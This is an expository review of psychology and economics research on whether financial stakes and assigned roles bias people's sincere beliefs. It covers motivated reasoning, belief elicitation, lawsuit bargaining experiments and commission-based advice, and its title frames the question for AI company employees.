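# Do Financial Stakes Bias Sincere Judgment? The Evidence, and What It Implies for AI Company Employees

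## What it means for money to bias a sincere judgment

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors and lenders, but the company usually pays the auditor and helps choose who gets the work. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's duty to judge or advise well competes with a personal gain from one answer. Physicians who accept payments from drug makers also face one, as do advisers who earn commissions on what they recommend and employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies who own shares in their employer and speak publicly about how it handles risk. Each has a stake, meaning they gain or lose financially depending on which answer others accept or which turns out to be true. Few people doubt that stakes affect what people say. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have studied the harder question of whether stakes also affect what people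 believe.

Suppose the auditor's client owns a warehouse of unsold goods. The evidence supports a value of $14 million, but the auditor approves $17 million. The auditor may be lying, privately believing the goods are worth $14 million but approving more to keep the client. Another explanation is a changed belief. The auditor wants to keep the client, so he or she reads the sales records generously and comes to believe that $17 million is right. The remaining possibility is selection, where beliefs differ because people with certain views take or keep a job, not because the job changed their views. Here, the client would have looked for an auditor who already valued unsold goods generously.

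A sincere judgment is what a person privately believes, as opposed to what they say for advantage, so money biases it only when it changes the belief. The distinction affects which remedies work. Fines can deter an auditor who knows the true figure and hides it, but they are much less effective against one who believes the $17 million figure. If the auditor was chosen for an opinion they already held, changing how they earn the fee won't change that opinion, and the remedy is to change who appoints the auditor.

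Self-serving bias is a systematic tilt of judgment towards the answer that benefits the person judging, whatever the cause. One possible cause is motivated reasoning, which means gathering and weighing evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. A role effect is a shift in judgment that comes from being assigned to a side, even when pay does not depend on that side's success. For example, a salaried defence lawyer who earns the same regardless of the verdict may still come to think the client is innocent after months of building the case. Outside the laboratory, financial stakes and roles nearly always occur together, so it is hard to attribute a bias to the money in particular.

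### How a wish can become a belief

Early psychologists assumed that people can believe things because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that every experiment on the subject could be explained another way. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes their objection that people may reach flattering conclusions simply because their existing beliefs make those conclusions look more plausible. For example, a student with years of good marks who blames one failure on a badly written exam may be reasoning soundly.

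Kunda explained how wanting a conclusion can affect a person's reasoning. She separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular one. Both operate through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories a person calls up and which rules of inference they apply. A person with a directional goal searches one-sidedly without noticing. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The auditor can therefore come to believe the $17 million figure without deciding to, by remembering a similar warehouse that sold well, thinking of a reason why last quarter was unusual, and looking no further. If the records had shown the goods rotting, the auditor probably could not have built a convincing case for that figure.

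In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, people made fewer errors of judgment when they were told, before seeing the information, that they would have to justify their views to others. Telling them afterwards, just before they gave their answer, made no difference. Bias seems to arise, or be corrected, while people take in the evidence. Kunda also warns that wanting to be accurate does not always help. Incentives and admonitions left several well-known biases in place, probably because people had no better method to use.

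She says little about where the wishes come from. Economists have tried to explain this. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, treat beliefs as goods that people consume and invest in. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold, such as the belief that one is honest or that one's savings are safe. Others are useful. Confidence keeps a person at a hard task, and someone who believes their own pitch delivers it better. But false beliefs also lead to bad decisions later. People trade accuracy against desirability, usually without being aware of it, and they do so in several ways. An auditor might avoid ordering the extra stock count (strategic ignorance), or order it and explain away the result (reality denial). They might also sign quickly and later take the quick signature as proof that nothing was wrong, which Bénabou and Tirole would call self-signalling.

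Bénabou and Tirole argue that money biases judgment through what they call stakes-dependent beliefs. The more a person holds of an asset that is hard to sell, such as a house, a block of securities or a specialised skill, the more reason they have to deceive themselves after bad news. Within a firm, the stakes also depend on what colleagues do. If other people's refusal to face bad news makes the eventual loss worse, everyone finds the truth harder to face, and denial can spread, typically from top management downwards. Expertise does not obviously protect against this. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which the people who scored highest on numeracy and reflective thinking were less prone than others to self-serving rationalisation on neutral questions, but more prone to it on charged ones such as gun control.

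### A simple model

The trade-off between accuracy and desirability fits in one line. A person chooses a belief b to maximise

s·b − (c/2)(b − e)²

where e is the estimate the evidence supports, s is the strength of the wish for a higher number, and c is the cost of distortion, which includes both the effort of explaining evidence away and the expected price of mistakes. The benefit rises steadily with b. The penalty rises with the square of the distance from e, so a small distortion costs almost nothing and a large one costs a great deal. At the best point one more unit of belief brings as much benefit as cost, so s = c(b − e), which gives

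b = e + s/c.

For the auditor, let e = 14, s = 6 and c = 2. Then the belief is b = 14 + 6/2 = 17. With no wish, s = 0 and the belief stays at 14. The numbers are invented, and the claim is only that people behave roughly as if they did this calculation.

Models like this are common. Thaler (2021), in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, uses one for people judging whether a message is true. It combines a linear wish with a quadratic payoff for accuracy, so a person's answer equals the honest probability plus half the strength of the wish. This is the formula above with c = 2, except that the answer is capped to stay between 0 and 1. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, build a closely related model for people waiting to learn whether they will get an electric shock.

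Three predictions follow:

- **Bias grows with the stake.** If s doubles to 12, the auditor's belief goes from 17 to 20.
- **Bias shrinks when someone pays for accuracy.** A bonus that falls off with the square of the error adds to the cost of distortion. If it raises c from 2 to 6, the belief drops to 15.
- **Bias grows when the evidence is ambiguous.** Vague records are easier to explain away, so c is lower. At c = 1 the belief is 20. This is Kunda's point about justification, put into algebra.

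The prediction about accuracy pay is the contested one. Mayraz (2011) argues in *Priors and Desires* that high stakes reduce bias only indirectly, by giving people a reason to collect more information, and that substantial bias can otherwise persist. On this view, wishful thinking is a flaw in how people form beliefs, and they are not weighing the benefits of a biased belief against its drawbacks. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models such a flaw by giving each possible state of the world extra weight according to how good it would be for the person. If the good state gets triple weight, someone whose evidence puts its probability at 50 percent will believe 75 percent, while someone whose evidence puts it at 5 percent will believe about 14 percent. The bias still depends on the stake and on how uncertain the evidence leaves the person, but the formula does not include payment for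 accuracy.

The two approaches can lead to the same beliefs. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) proves that people who choose their beliefs subject to a penalty will, for one standard way of measuring that penalty, form reweighted beliefs of this kind. Finding that bias rises with stakes or ambiguity therefore does little to distinguish the two approaches. Experiments that vary the payment for accuracy are more informative.

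The formula describes a liar as well as it describes a believer. If b is the figure the auditor reports, s is the gain from inflating it and c is the fear of getting caught, the formula again gives 17, though the auditor still privately believes 14. The formula also fits selection, where an auditor with no wish for a particular answer started with an estimate of 17. Someone who sees only the signed accounts cannot tell which of these cases produced them.

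### Separating belief from talk

Researchers have four main tools for finding out what people privately believe. The most common is the accuracy incentive, a payment for a private estimate that is close to the truth. For example, a researcher might ask each side in a dispute, in confidence, what a neutral judge would award, and pay them if their estimate is close. An insincere answer would lose them money and persuade nobody, so if each side's estimate still favours itself, both sides probably believe what they say.

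One weakness of the method is hedging. In an experiment in Mayraz's *Wishful Thinking* (2011), "Farmers" earned more if the price of wheat rose and "Bakers" earned more if it fell, and both earned a bonus for predicting the price accurately. A cautious Farmer might deliberately predict a low price, to be sure of some income from the bonus if wheat sold badly. Such hedging makes a bias look smaller than it is. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) raises a more basic difficulty. The usual payment schemes reveal a person's belief only if the person has no stake in the outcome, and ordinary choices cannot confirm that this is so. This is a problem for research on people who do have stakes. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) offers a partial solution, which is to add a choice between two lotteries that shows whether a person's report differs from their belief,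 and in which direction.

Participants can also misunderstand the payment. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020) studied the binarized scoring rule, a leading scheme that pays people in chances to win a prize. When participants had clear information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40 percent and only 15 percent of people consistently reported the truth. They were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numbers describing the incentives. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that false reports lean towards the centre of the scale, which could hide part of a real gap between two sides. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) analyses a further problem, which is that payment may change the behaviour under study. If people earn more for being sure whether their answer was right, they have a reason to pick an answer they can be sure about, even one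 they know is wrong.

A narrowing gap is harder to interpret than a persistent one, because the payment may have stopped people from lying or may have made biased people reconsider. The second happens in the model, where the auditor's belief itself falls from 17 to 15. The paid answer is then sincere, but it understates the bias the auditor would have on an ordinary working day.

Bets work on a similar principle. Someone who says that a company will meet its targets can put money on it at stated odds. But a bet creates a stake of its own. Mayraz describes a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster in which people at a racetrack became more confident in a horse after betting on it. A bet can also serve as insurance. An employee with most of their savings in company shares might sensibly bet against the company while expecting it to do well. And a bet needs an outcome that both parties can check, such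 as whether the company reports a loss this year, which rules out questions like whether the company acts responsibly.

Choices that people make with their own money are a less artificial sign of what they believe, because no researcher sets them up. Bénabou and Tirole cite Cheng, Raina and Xiong's study of Wall Street managers in the mortgage business, who were more likely than comparable outsiders to buy homes for themselves at the peak of the housing bubble. People who privately expected a crash would be unlikely to do that. Such choices are harder to interpret when rules or taxes keep people from selling, or when people hold on to an asset to show loyalty. They also reveal little beyond beliefs about price. An employee might keep every share because they think the firm's profits are secure, even if they also think its products are dangerous.

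Accuracy incentives, bets and personal investments can all show that a belief is sincere without showing that the stake produced it. A lifelong optimist who joined the firm out of optimism would pass each of these tests. Randomly assigning the stake removes that problem, and the remaining tool also varies when people learn what their stake is. Everyone reads the same file, but some learn which side they are on before reading and others only afterwards. Both groups have the same reason to lie, so lying alone should produce the same gap between the two sides' judgments in each group. If the gap is larger among those who knew beforehand, the stake has affected how they read. Babcock, Loewenstein and two co-authors ran this test in 1995 using a lawsuit over a traffic accident, and the two sides' predictions diverged far less when people learned their side after reading. *Explaining Bargaining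 Impasse*, a later review by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information.

The timing test still does not isolate the effect of money. Mayraz notes that people preparing to argue a case may concentrate on the points favouring their side and later remember those best, even if they have no wish for that side to be right. An unpaid role could have the same effect. The test also misses any bias that arises after the reading, since people who learn their side late can still reweigh what they remember. And it is very hard to run in a real workplace, where most people know what they stand to gain before they see any evidence.

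## Negotiation and debate experiments with randomly assigned sides

The lawsuit in the 1995 timing test came from a real road accident in Texas. A motorist hit a motorcyclist from behind at an intersection with poor sight lines, and the motorcyclist sued for $100,000. No witness saw the collision. The motorist admitted drinking earlier that day, but the evidence conflicted on whether this had impaired him. The motorcyclist may also have been careless, and under Texas law he would get nothing if his negligence exceeded the motorist's. Researchers used this case file repeatedly between 1993 and 2019 because sensible people can read it and reach very different awards.

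### The motorcycle case

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2006), describes the procedure. One person is randomly assigned to be the plaintiff and another to be the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. Before negotiating, they guess how much a judge who saw the same pages awarded and say what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earns a $1 bonus.

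They then have 30 minutes to settle. The defendant starts with $10 in real money, and every $10,000 in the case is worth $1. Every five minutes, both sides submit secret offers. If the offers overlap, the case settles at the midpoint, and if they don't, each side owes another $5,000 in legal fees. After six failed rounds, the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect, and each side has lost $25,000 in fees. The plaintiff then leaves with about 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. If they had settled for the same amount immediately, they would have left with $3.06 and $6.94. Failing to settle therefore loses them half of the original $10, so two people who expected the same award would have every reason to agree at once.

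Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock published the first experiment with this case in 1993, using 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', a gap of nearly half the award itself. The gap between the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement was larger, at $17,709. Stark and Milyavsky add that the "judge" was really an expert in civil litigation who had read the file and put a value on it. This does not weaken the result, because the researchers compared the two sides with each other and not with a correct answer. Participants were assigned to sides at random, so a systematic gap means that at least one side was wrong.

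The guesses were probably sincere, though the bonus is weak evidence for that. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) points out that the bonus was at most $1, while people were bargaining over $10. Someone focused on winning might not have bothered to give an honest estimate.

How people bargained is more persuasive evidence that their guesses were sincere. Pairs whose guesses were far apart took longer to settle and more often failed to settle at all. In a later experiment with the same case, reported in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 among the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 among the 10 who did not. A plaintiff who said $60,000 but privately believed the figure was $30,000 would have expected to lose money by holding out. Still, stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to compromise,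 and then the biased guess would not have caused the failure to settle.

### Learning one's side before or after reading

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995) dealt with that possibility by varying when people learned their sides. One group knew before reading the file, and the other found out only after making their guesses, just before negotiating. Stubborn people were equally likely to be in either group.

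Among pairs who knew their sides while reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned their sides afterwards. Plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses differed by roughly $18,500 in the first group and $7,000 in the second. People in the second group did not yet have a side when they guessed, so any gap between them was due to chance, and they also had no reason to shade their answers. The guesses alone are therefore not enough to rule out lying in the first group.

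The settlement rates are better evidence. By the time they negotiated, everyone knew their side, had the same money at stake and faced the same fees, so everyone had the same reason to bluff. Yet those who knew their side when they read the file failed to settle far more often than those who learned it afterward. The most likely explanation is that knowing their side changed how they read the evidence, and that they then held out for what they believed they would get in court. Autor's slides explain that the design was based on the idea that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate already made. They also report that, once the analysis accounts for differences in the two sides' perceptions, the timing of learning one's side no longer seems to affect settlement.

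The late group read without a side, but they also wrote down a neutral guess before getting a side. Committing to a number might have restrained them later, even if reading without a side made no difference.

*Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) provides some direct evidence on how having a side affects reading. In one experiment, 180 people negotiated teachers' salaries as either the union or the school board. Some pairs also received background information that a separate group of readers had judged balanced. Afterwards, these negotiators recalled an average of 4.18 facts favouring their own side and 3.52 favouring the other. The information also raised the salary the union side considered fair from about $25,120 to $25,270, but had no clear effect on the board side. This partly supports the prediction that ambiguous evidence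 leaves more room for bias. In a smaller experiment by Thompson and Loewenstein, 21 pairs of business students bargained over factory wages. Each extra 10 cents of disagreement over the fair hourly wage was associated with about 1.4 more days on strike.

Researchers disagree about whether the bias comes from what people remember or from how much weight they give each argument (selective evaluation). Thompson and Loewenstein found that people rated the facts they recalled as equally important whichever side those facts favoured. This is some evidence against selective evaluation, the explanation Babcock and Loewenstein prefer.

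### A smaller effect in the 2019 replication

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the timing test in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their side before reading, but the effect was much smaller than in 1995. A Bayesian analysis, which measures how far the new data should shift confidence between competing hypotheses, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful.

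These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. An analysis of this kind typically compares "no effect" with "an effect about as large as the original one", and a small positive result can be closer to the first. Suppose the original effect was a rise of 22 percentage points in failed settlements, and a repeat finds a rise of 7 points with a standard error of 6. If errors follow a bell curve, the fit between this result and a true effect of size d is

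exp(−(7 − d)² / (2 × 6²)).

This gives 0.51 for no effect and 0.04 for an effect of 22 points, so "no effect" fits more than ten times better. But a true effect of 7 points gives 1, which is twice as good a fit as no effect. The best single estimate is still positive. (The figures for the repeat are invented. The 22 points are the difference between the 28 and 6 percent in the 1995 test.)

Hippel and Hoeppner judge their replication a success because of the direction of the effect and the pattern behind it. In their data, self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's side on settlement. That supports Babcock and Loewenstein's explanation over the one based on memory, though less firmly than an experiment that changed the weighting directly would. The replication gives good reason to distrust the size of the 1995 effect. It also leaves open the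 possibility that learning one's side before rather than after reading the case makes little or no difference to settlement in this setting.

### Warnings and lists of weaknesses

If the bias comes from neglecting the other side's evidence, making people look at that evidence should reduce it. Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1997 with 98 business students, who were bargaining for points towards a course grade. After reading the file, half of them had to write down the weaknesses in their own case. The results for the two groups of pairs were as follows:

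| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

These differences are large but come from few people. Nine of 26 pairs failed without a list, and one of 23 failed with a list. The estimate of the remaining gap is also imprecise. Its standard error is $6,091, so the data are compatible with no gap or with a gap of about $16,000.

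In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, warning people about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. Those who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This fits the theory that people distort evidence without noticing, since they wouldn't try to correct a distortion they didn't see. A list of weaknesses helps because it doesn't depend on people admitting that they are biased.

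The original materials, which Stark and Milyavsky obtained, show that the 1997 exercise also contained a warning. Students first read that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants' and that wide gaps led to costly failures. The list probably made the difference, since warnings alone had failed, but the two together may have worked better than a list alone. Students may also have inferred from the warning what the researchers hoped to see.

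Stark and Milyavsky then ran their own version with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who took the part of the parties' lawyers. They raised the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation and offered gift cards worth $50 or $100 for the ten guesses closest to the award. Without a list of weaknesses, guesses on the plaintiff's side were $8,172 higher than on the defendant's, which fell just short of statistical significance. The gap in what students considered fair was twice as large, at $16,351, and was statistically significant. Listing weaknesses eliminated the gap in guesses but left a gap of $15,684 in judgments of fairness.

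The remedy may therefore work for questions with a checkable answer but not for questions about what is right. A student who lists three weaknesses has reason to expect a lower award, but can still feel that the client deserves more. The result also fits the idea that people can skew a judgment further when nothing can prove it wrong.

The remedy may also fail with people who have more at stake. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study in which Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked practising lawyers to predict the results of their own pending cases. A similar exercise did not make those lawyers less overconfident. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that deeper investment in a real case makes people harder to correct.

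### Law students, interns and debaters with no money on their side

In the original accident experiments, participants assigned to be the plaintiff both played that role and earned more if the award was larger. Other researchers have assigned people a role without paying them for their side's success.

Engel and Glöckner randomly assigned 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in the trial of an employee accused of stealing €5,200 from his company's safe. The students read the evidence and spent 20 minutes sketching an argument for their side. They learned only afterwards that they would earn €5 for correctly predicting how real judges had decided the case. By then their role was over, nobody would read the prediction as advocacy, and they could earn money only by being accurate. Even so, 64 percent of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction,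 compared with 50 percent of the defence interns.

A second experiment, with 92 people, offered a one-in-ten chance of €100 for a correct prediction. The gap was about the same, 56 percent against 40 percent. Engel and Glöckner conclude that a high incentive for accuracy does not remove the bias, but the expected value of the prize was only €10. The gap in the second experiment was not quite statistically significant, even on a lenient one-sided test, though the two results are more convincing together than either is alone.

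Engel and Glöckner also measured how the students' interpretation of the evidence changed. Before the trial, students rated the same kinds of evidence in unrelated everyday stories. For example, they rated how far to trust a witness who was 95 percent sure of having seen a colleague delivering flowers. They rated the evidence again after the trial. Prosecution interns now gave much less weight to facts that pointed to innocence, and defence interns gave less to facts that pointed to guilt. Neither group changed its view of its own side's facts very much. Differences in which pages the students looked up did not explain the effect of the role.

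Engel and Glöckner attribute this to a general tendency to fit evidence into a coherent story. Once someone has built a story in which Hans is guilty, the witness who saw him across town shortly after the theft starts to look unreliable. On this account, the person need not want Hans to be guilty, and a later reward for accuracy does little because they already see the evidence differently. This is a problem for the simple model in which people trade accuracy against desirability, so that paying for accuracy reduces the bias. However, students learned of the reward only after they had formed their view, so the experiment does not show how they would have judged the case if they had known about it while reading.

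Legal training does not seem to prevent the effect. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 students at two leading American law schools argue an insider-trading case in a mock Supreme Court. About 50 percent of those arguing for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40 percent of those playing the judges and 20 percent of those arguing against it. Most students made their prediction within 40 minutes of learning their side. The gap was no larger for students in one semester who had learned their side five days before predicting.

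Spamann also reminded some students, before they answered, that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. The reminder did little, if anything, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out a sizeable benefit. He mentions a more demanding remedy that has worked, in which Mark Schweizer asked non-lawyers to estimate separately each probability that the answer depended on, and then showed them what their estimates implied.

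Nobody paid Spamann's students for an accurate prediction, but the survey was anonymous and they had nothing to gain by misreporting. Eigen and Listokin, in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (2012), found the same tendency among law students at the end of moot court competitions. The typical student had prepared for more than 30 hours, and on average each side thought the law favoured it. Spamann notes that the assignment of sides was effectively random at only three of the four schools.

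Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debaters at international competitions, who have far more practice at arguing both sides. The competitions randomly assign each team a side of the motion, often shortly before the debate begins. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to argue, and they became more confident in its strength, even though they could earn money for accurate answers. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and when the payment for accuracy was increased tenfold. These results are stronger evidence of sincere belief than those from the accident case, with its $1 bonus, and they show that the effect also occurs in experienced debaters.

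### Disputes outside the laboratory

Babcock and Loewenstein also looked for the bias in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. In such negotiations, each side argues that pay should match what similar districts offer. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how the researchers sent letters to school board presidents and union heads, asking which other districts were comparable to their own. The two sides gave self-serving lists, and strikes were more common where the lists differed more.

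This shows that the pattern exists among experienced people in disputes that matter to them, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. According to Autor's slides, the lists may have been strategic statements, and some third factor could explain both the lists and the strikes. Years of bad relations in a district, for example, could produce both. Nobody assigned these people their sides, so people who already favored one side may have been more likely to end up on it. It is also unclear whether money was responsible. A board president who keeps salaries down does not personally receive the savings, so loyalty to the role is at least as plausible an explanation for the board's side.

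Studies of real lawsuits have similar limits. Stark and Milyavsky cite an analysis of 2,000 civil trials in California in which 61 percent of plaintiffs and 24 percent of defendants got a worse result at trial than the other side's last offer. Because cases reach trial only when somebody turns down a settlement, these figures overrepresent people who were too optimistic.

### What the designs can separate

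None of these experiments isolates the effect of money. Doing so would require giving everyone the same file and the same roles, and then paying half of them according to the outcome and the other half a flat fee. If the two sides' guesses were further apart among those paid by outcome, money would be the cause of the difference. The experiments instead used these combinations:

| Experiment | Reward if own side did well | Reward for accuracy |
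|---|---|---|
| Accident case, 1993 to 1997 | Money or course grade | About $1, or points towards a grade |
| Stark and Milyavsky | None | $50 or $100 for the ten closest guesses |
| Engel and Glöckner, first two experiments | None | €5, or a one-in-ten chance of €100 |
| Spamann | None | None |
| Schwardmann and colleagues | Competitive success | Money |

The rows without a financial reward for one's side show that a role can shift judgment without money, but they don't rule out an additional effect of money. The closest available comparison is between the 1993 experiment, where people earned more if their side did well, and Stark and Milyavsky's, where they did not. The gap between the two sides' judgments of fairness was almost the same in both experiments (0.53 and 0.49 standard deviations). The gap in guesses was larger in the 1993 experiment (0.42 against 0.24). The money might explain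 that difference, but Stark and Milyavsky also paid more for accuracy, ran the study online and cast students as lawyers instead of as the parties themselves.

The opposite design keeps the financial stake but removes the role, so people gain from one answer without having a side to argue. Experiments on commissions come closer to this design, and some use the same timing test.

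## Laboratory experiments on commissions and wishful belief

In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them an extra $1 if they recommended investment A. Some advisers learned about this commission before they looked at the investments, while others learned about it only after weighing A and B privately. As in the 1995 timing test, all of them had the same reason to lie when they gave their answer.

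Gneezy and colleagues also varied how easy it was to defend A. Suppose A pays $4 or $6 with equal chances. If B pays $2 or $10, it offers more on average but at greater risk, and a sensible client might want either. If B pays $4 or $10, it is at least as good as A in every outcome, though an adviser could still think that the two are much the same when things go badly. If B pays $8 or $10, A has nothing in its favour. These payoffs are only illustrations, but the comparisons in the experiment followed the same progression:

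| Comparison | Recommended A, learned of the $1 first | Recommended A, learned of it after weighing |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off between risk and reward | Over 60% | 33% |
| B at least as good in every outcome | 53% | 25% |
| B plainly better | About 30% | About 30% |

When B was plainly better, about 30 percent of advisers still recommended A. Few of them can have believed A was better, so apart from any who misread the options, they seem to have knowingly recommended the worse option for the dollar. In the other comparisons, advisers who learned of the dollar late recommended A at about the same rate. Learning of it early raised that rate by more than 25 percentage points, but only when advisers could find some argument for A.

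The gap between the groups disappeared when B was plainly better. This is evidence against another explanation of the gap, that advisers who heard about the dollar first decided to take it and never studied the investments, so their beliefs never changed. Such advisers would have recommended A just as readily in that comparison. This explanation could still hold only if B's advantage was so obvious that even advisers who were not really looking noticed it.

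The simple model predicts that bias shrinks steadily as the evidence gets clearer. Here the gap was about as large with a weak excuse as with a good one, and it disappeared when there was no excuse. This fits Kunda's account better, in which people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a way to justify it.

In online follow-ups, Gneezy and colleagues asked advisers what they believed about the investments and which one they would choose for themselves. Both answers depended on when the advisers had learned of the commission, in the way expected if they were deceiving themselves. The choices are stronger evidence than the stated beliefs, because advisers earn no commission on investments they pick for themselves. An adviser who was knowingly misleading a client would recommend the investment that paid the commission but choose the other one for themselves.

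Even so, choosing A where there is a trade-off is not a factual mistake. Someone who comes to prefer A may have changed their attitude to risk without misjudging any probability. They may also want to look consistent to the experimenter.

### Advice after the commission has gone

If a commission changes what an adviser believes, the effect should outlast the commission. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) describes an experiment in which advisers chose among three risky options for a client who knew nothing about the odds. Option A was so risky that only someone who enjoys risk should want it. More than half of the advisers who were offered a small bonus for recommending A did so, compared with almost none of those who weren't.

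The advisers then chose an option for themselves, with no bonus for anyone. Just under 10 percent of the control group chose A. Those who had earlier been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to choose A. Finally, everyone advised a second client, again without a bonus. Almost none of the control group recommended A. Of those who had been offered the bonus, 30 percent did according to this summary, and 22.9 percent according to the full paper, *Persistent bias in advice-giving*.

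Chen and Gesche explain this by advisers' concern for their self-image. Advisers who recommend A for a bonus and then avoid it when the bonus is gone reveal, even to themselves, that money swayed them. Those who dislike that thought come to see A as a good option and act accordingly. They can then give the biased advice with a clear conscience.

The bonus raised recommendations of A by about 50 points or more, but raised advisers' own choices of A by less than 20. Most of the advisers who recommended A for the money would not take it themselves. Some may have thought the client liked risk more than they did, but most probably knew their advice was biased, while perhaps a third changed their own view of A.

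Chen and Gesche suggest that after a ban on commissions, such as Britain's for financial advice, advisers who earned them for years may keep giving the same advice in order to preserve a good opinion of their past conduct. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only a single bonus and decisions made shortly afterwards. Advisers in a real market also get complaints and see investments fail, which might correct them or might give them more to explain away.

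### A question with a right answer

Attitudes to risk complicate both of these experiments. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, used a game that also measures a factual belief. Product A has a 60 percent chance of paying $2. Product B has an 80 percent chance of paying $2 if its quality is high and a 40 percent chance if its quality is low, and each quality is equally likely. The adviser sees one random draw from B, either $2 or nothing, and then recommends a product. The adviser earns a 15-cent commission for recommending one particular product.

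Suppose the draw is worth nothing. A low-quality product gives that result 60 percent of the time and a high-quality one 20 percent of the time, so low quality is now three times as likely as high. The adviser should be 75 percent sure that B's quality is low. B is then worth

0.75 × $0.80 + 0.25 × $1.60 = $1.00

on average, compared with $1.20 for A. If the commission is for B, the adviser has a conflict of interest.

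Saccardo and Serra-Garcia began by randomly assigning people to see either the commission or the draw first. When the two conflicted, 79 percent of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid them, compared with 62 percent of those who saw the draw first. When the commission and the draw pointed to the same product, the order made no clear difference (89 and 86 percent). Both researchers had worked on *Bribing the Self*, so this is not an independent replication, but it confirms the timing effect in a new sample of 213 people facing a conflict, although the effect is smaller.

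In a much larger experiment, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose which to see first, and followed their choice with 75 percent probability. Advisers then estimated the probability that B's quality was low. They earned 15 cents for choosing the right ten-point range. They also gave an exact figure, which was unpaid but led to similar conclusions.

For draws worth nothing, the reported estimates imply these average beliefs among advisers who got the order they had asked for:

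| Situation | Average belief that B is low quality |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 75% |
| Draw agrees with the commission, either order | About 65% |
| Draw conflicts with the commission, draw seen first | About 63% |
| Draw conflicts with the commission, commission seen first | About 61% |

Everyone reacted too little to the draw, and slightly less when it was unwelcome. This difference between welcome and unwelcome news was statistically significant across both kinds of draw. The further difference between 63 and 61 percent was not significant at the usual threshold, and order had no clear effect when draws were worth $2. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia say they have suggestive but weak evidence that seeing the commission first adds to the slant.

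These shifts in belief are far too small to account for the advice. An adviser who is 61 percent sure that B is low quality should expect it to pay about $1.11, which is still less than A's $1.20. The average can include people who ignored the draw, though, and they would consider the products equally good and could recommend either without feeling dishonest. Some advisers may also have changed their view of what they owed the client, which the experiment did not measure. But on the one factual question with a known answer, the commission moved sincere judgment by a few percentage points, while most advisers with a conflict recommended the worse product.

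### How attention limits self-deception

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia adapt a model by Bénabou and Tirole to explain why the order matters. Let φ be the chance that the evidence conflicts with the adviser's commission, and λ the chance that the adviser takes the evidence in. If unwelcome evidence does register, the adviser pushes it out of mind with probability p. Later, the adviser has no bad news in mind and has to decide what that means. A person who reasons correctly will think that there was a conflict after all with probability

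r = φ(1 − λ + λp) / (1 − λ + λpφ).

With φ = 0.5 and no suppression (p = 0), r is 0.5, so an empty memory is not suspicious. But if the adviser always suppresses bad news (p = 1) and pays close attention (λ = 0.8), r rises to 0.83. Advisers who know that they notice most things and forget the unpleasant ones should therefore distrust their lack of bad memories. If they pay less attention (λ = 0.5), r is only 0.67, because they could easily have missed the evidence.

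In the model, seeing the commission first draws attention away from the evidence and lowers λ, which makes it easier for advisers to deceive themselves by suppressing bad news while still feeling honest. The belief data fit inattention better than self-deception, because advisers who chose to see the commission first, and did, responded less to the draw even when it favoured their commission.

### Learning the incentive late as a remedy

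These results suggest that people should judge the evidence before they learn what they stand to gain. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia put the commission and the draw on the same screen, advisers behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. Even when advisers saw the draw first, 62 percent of those with a conflict in the random-assignment experiment recommended the product that paid them.

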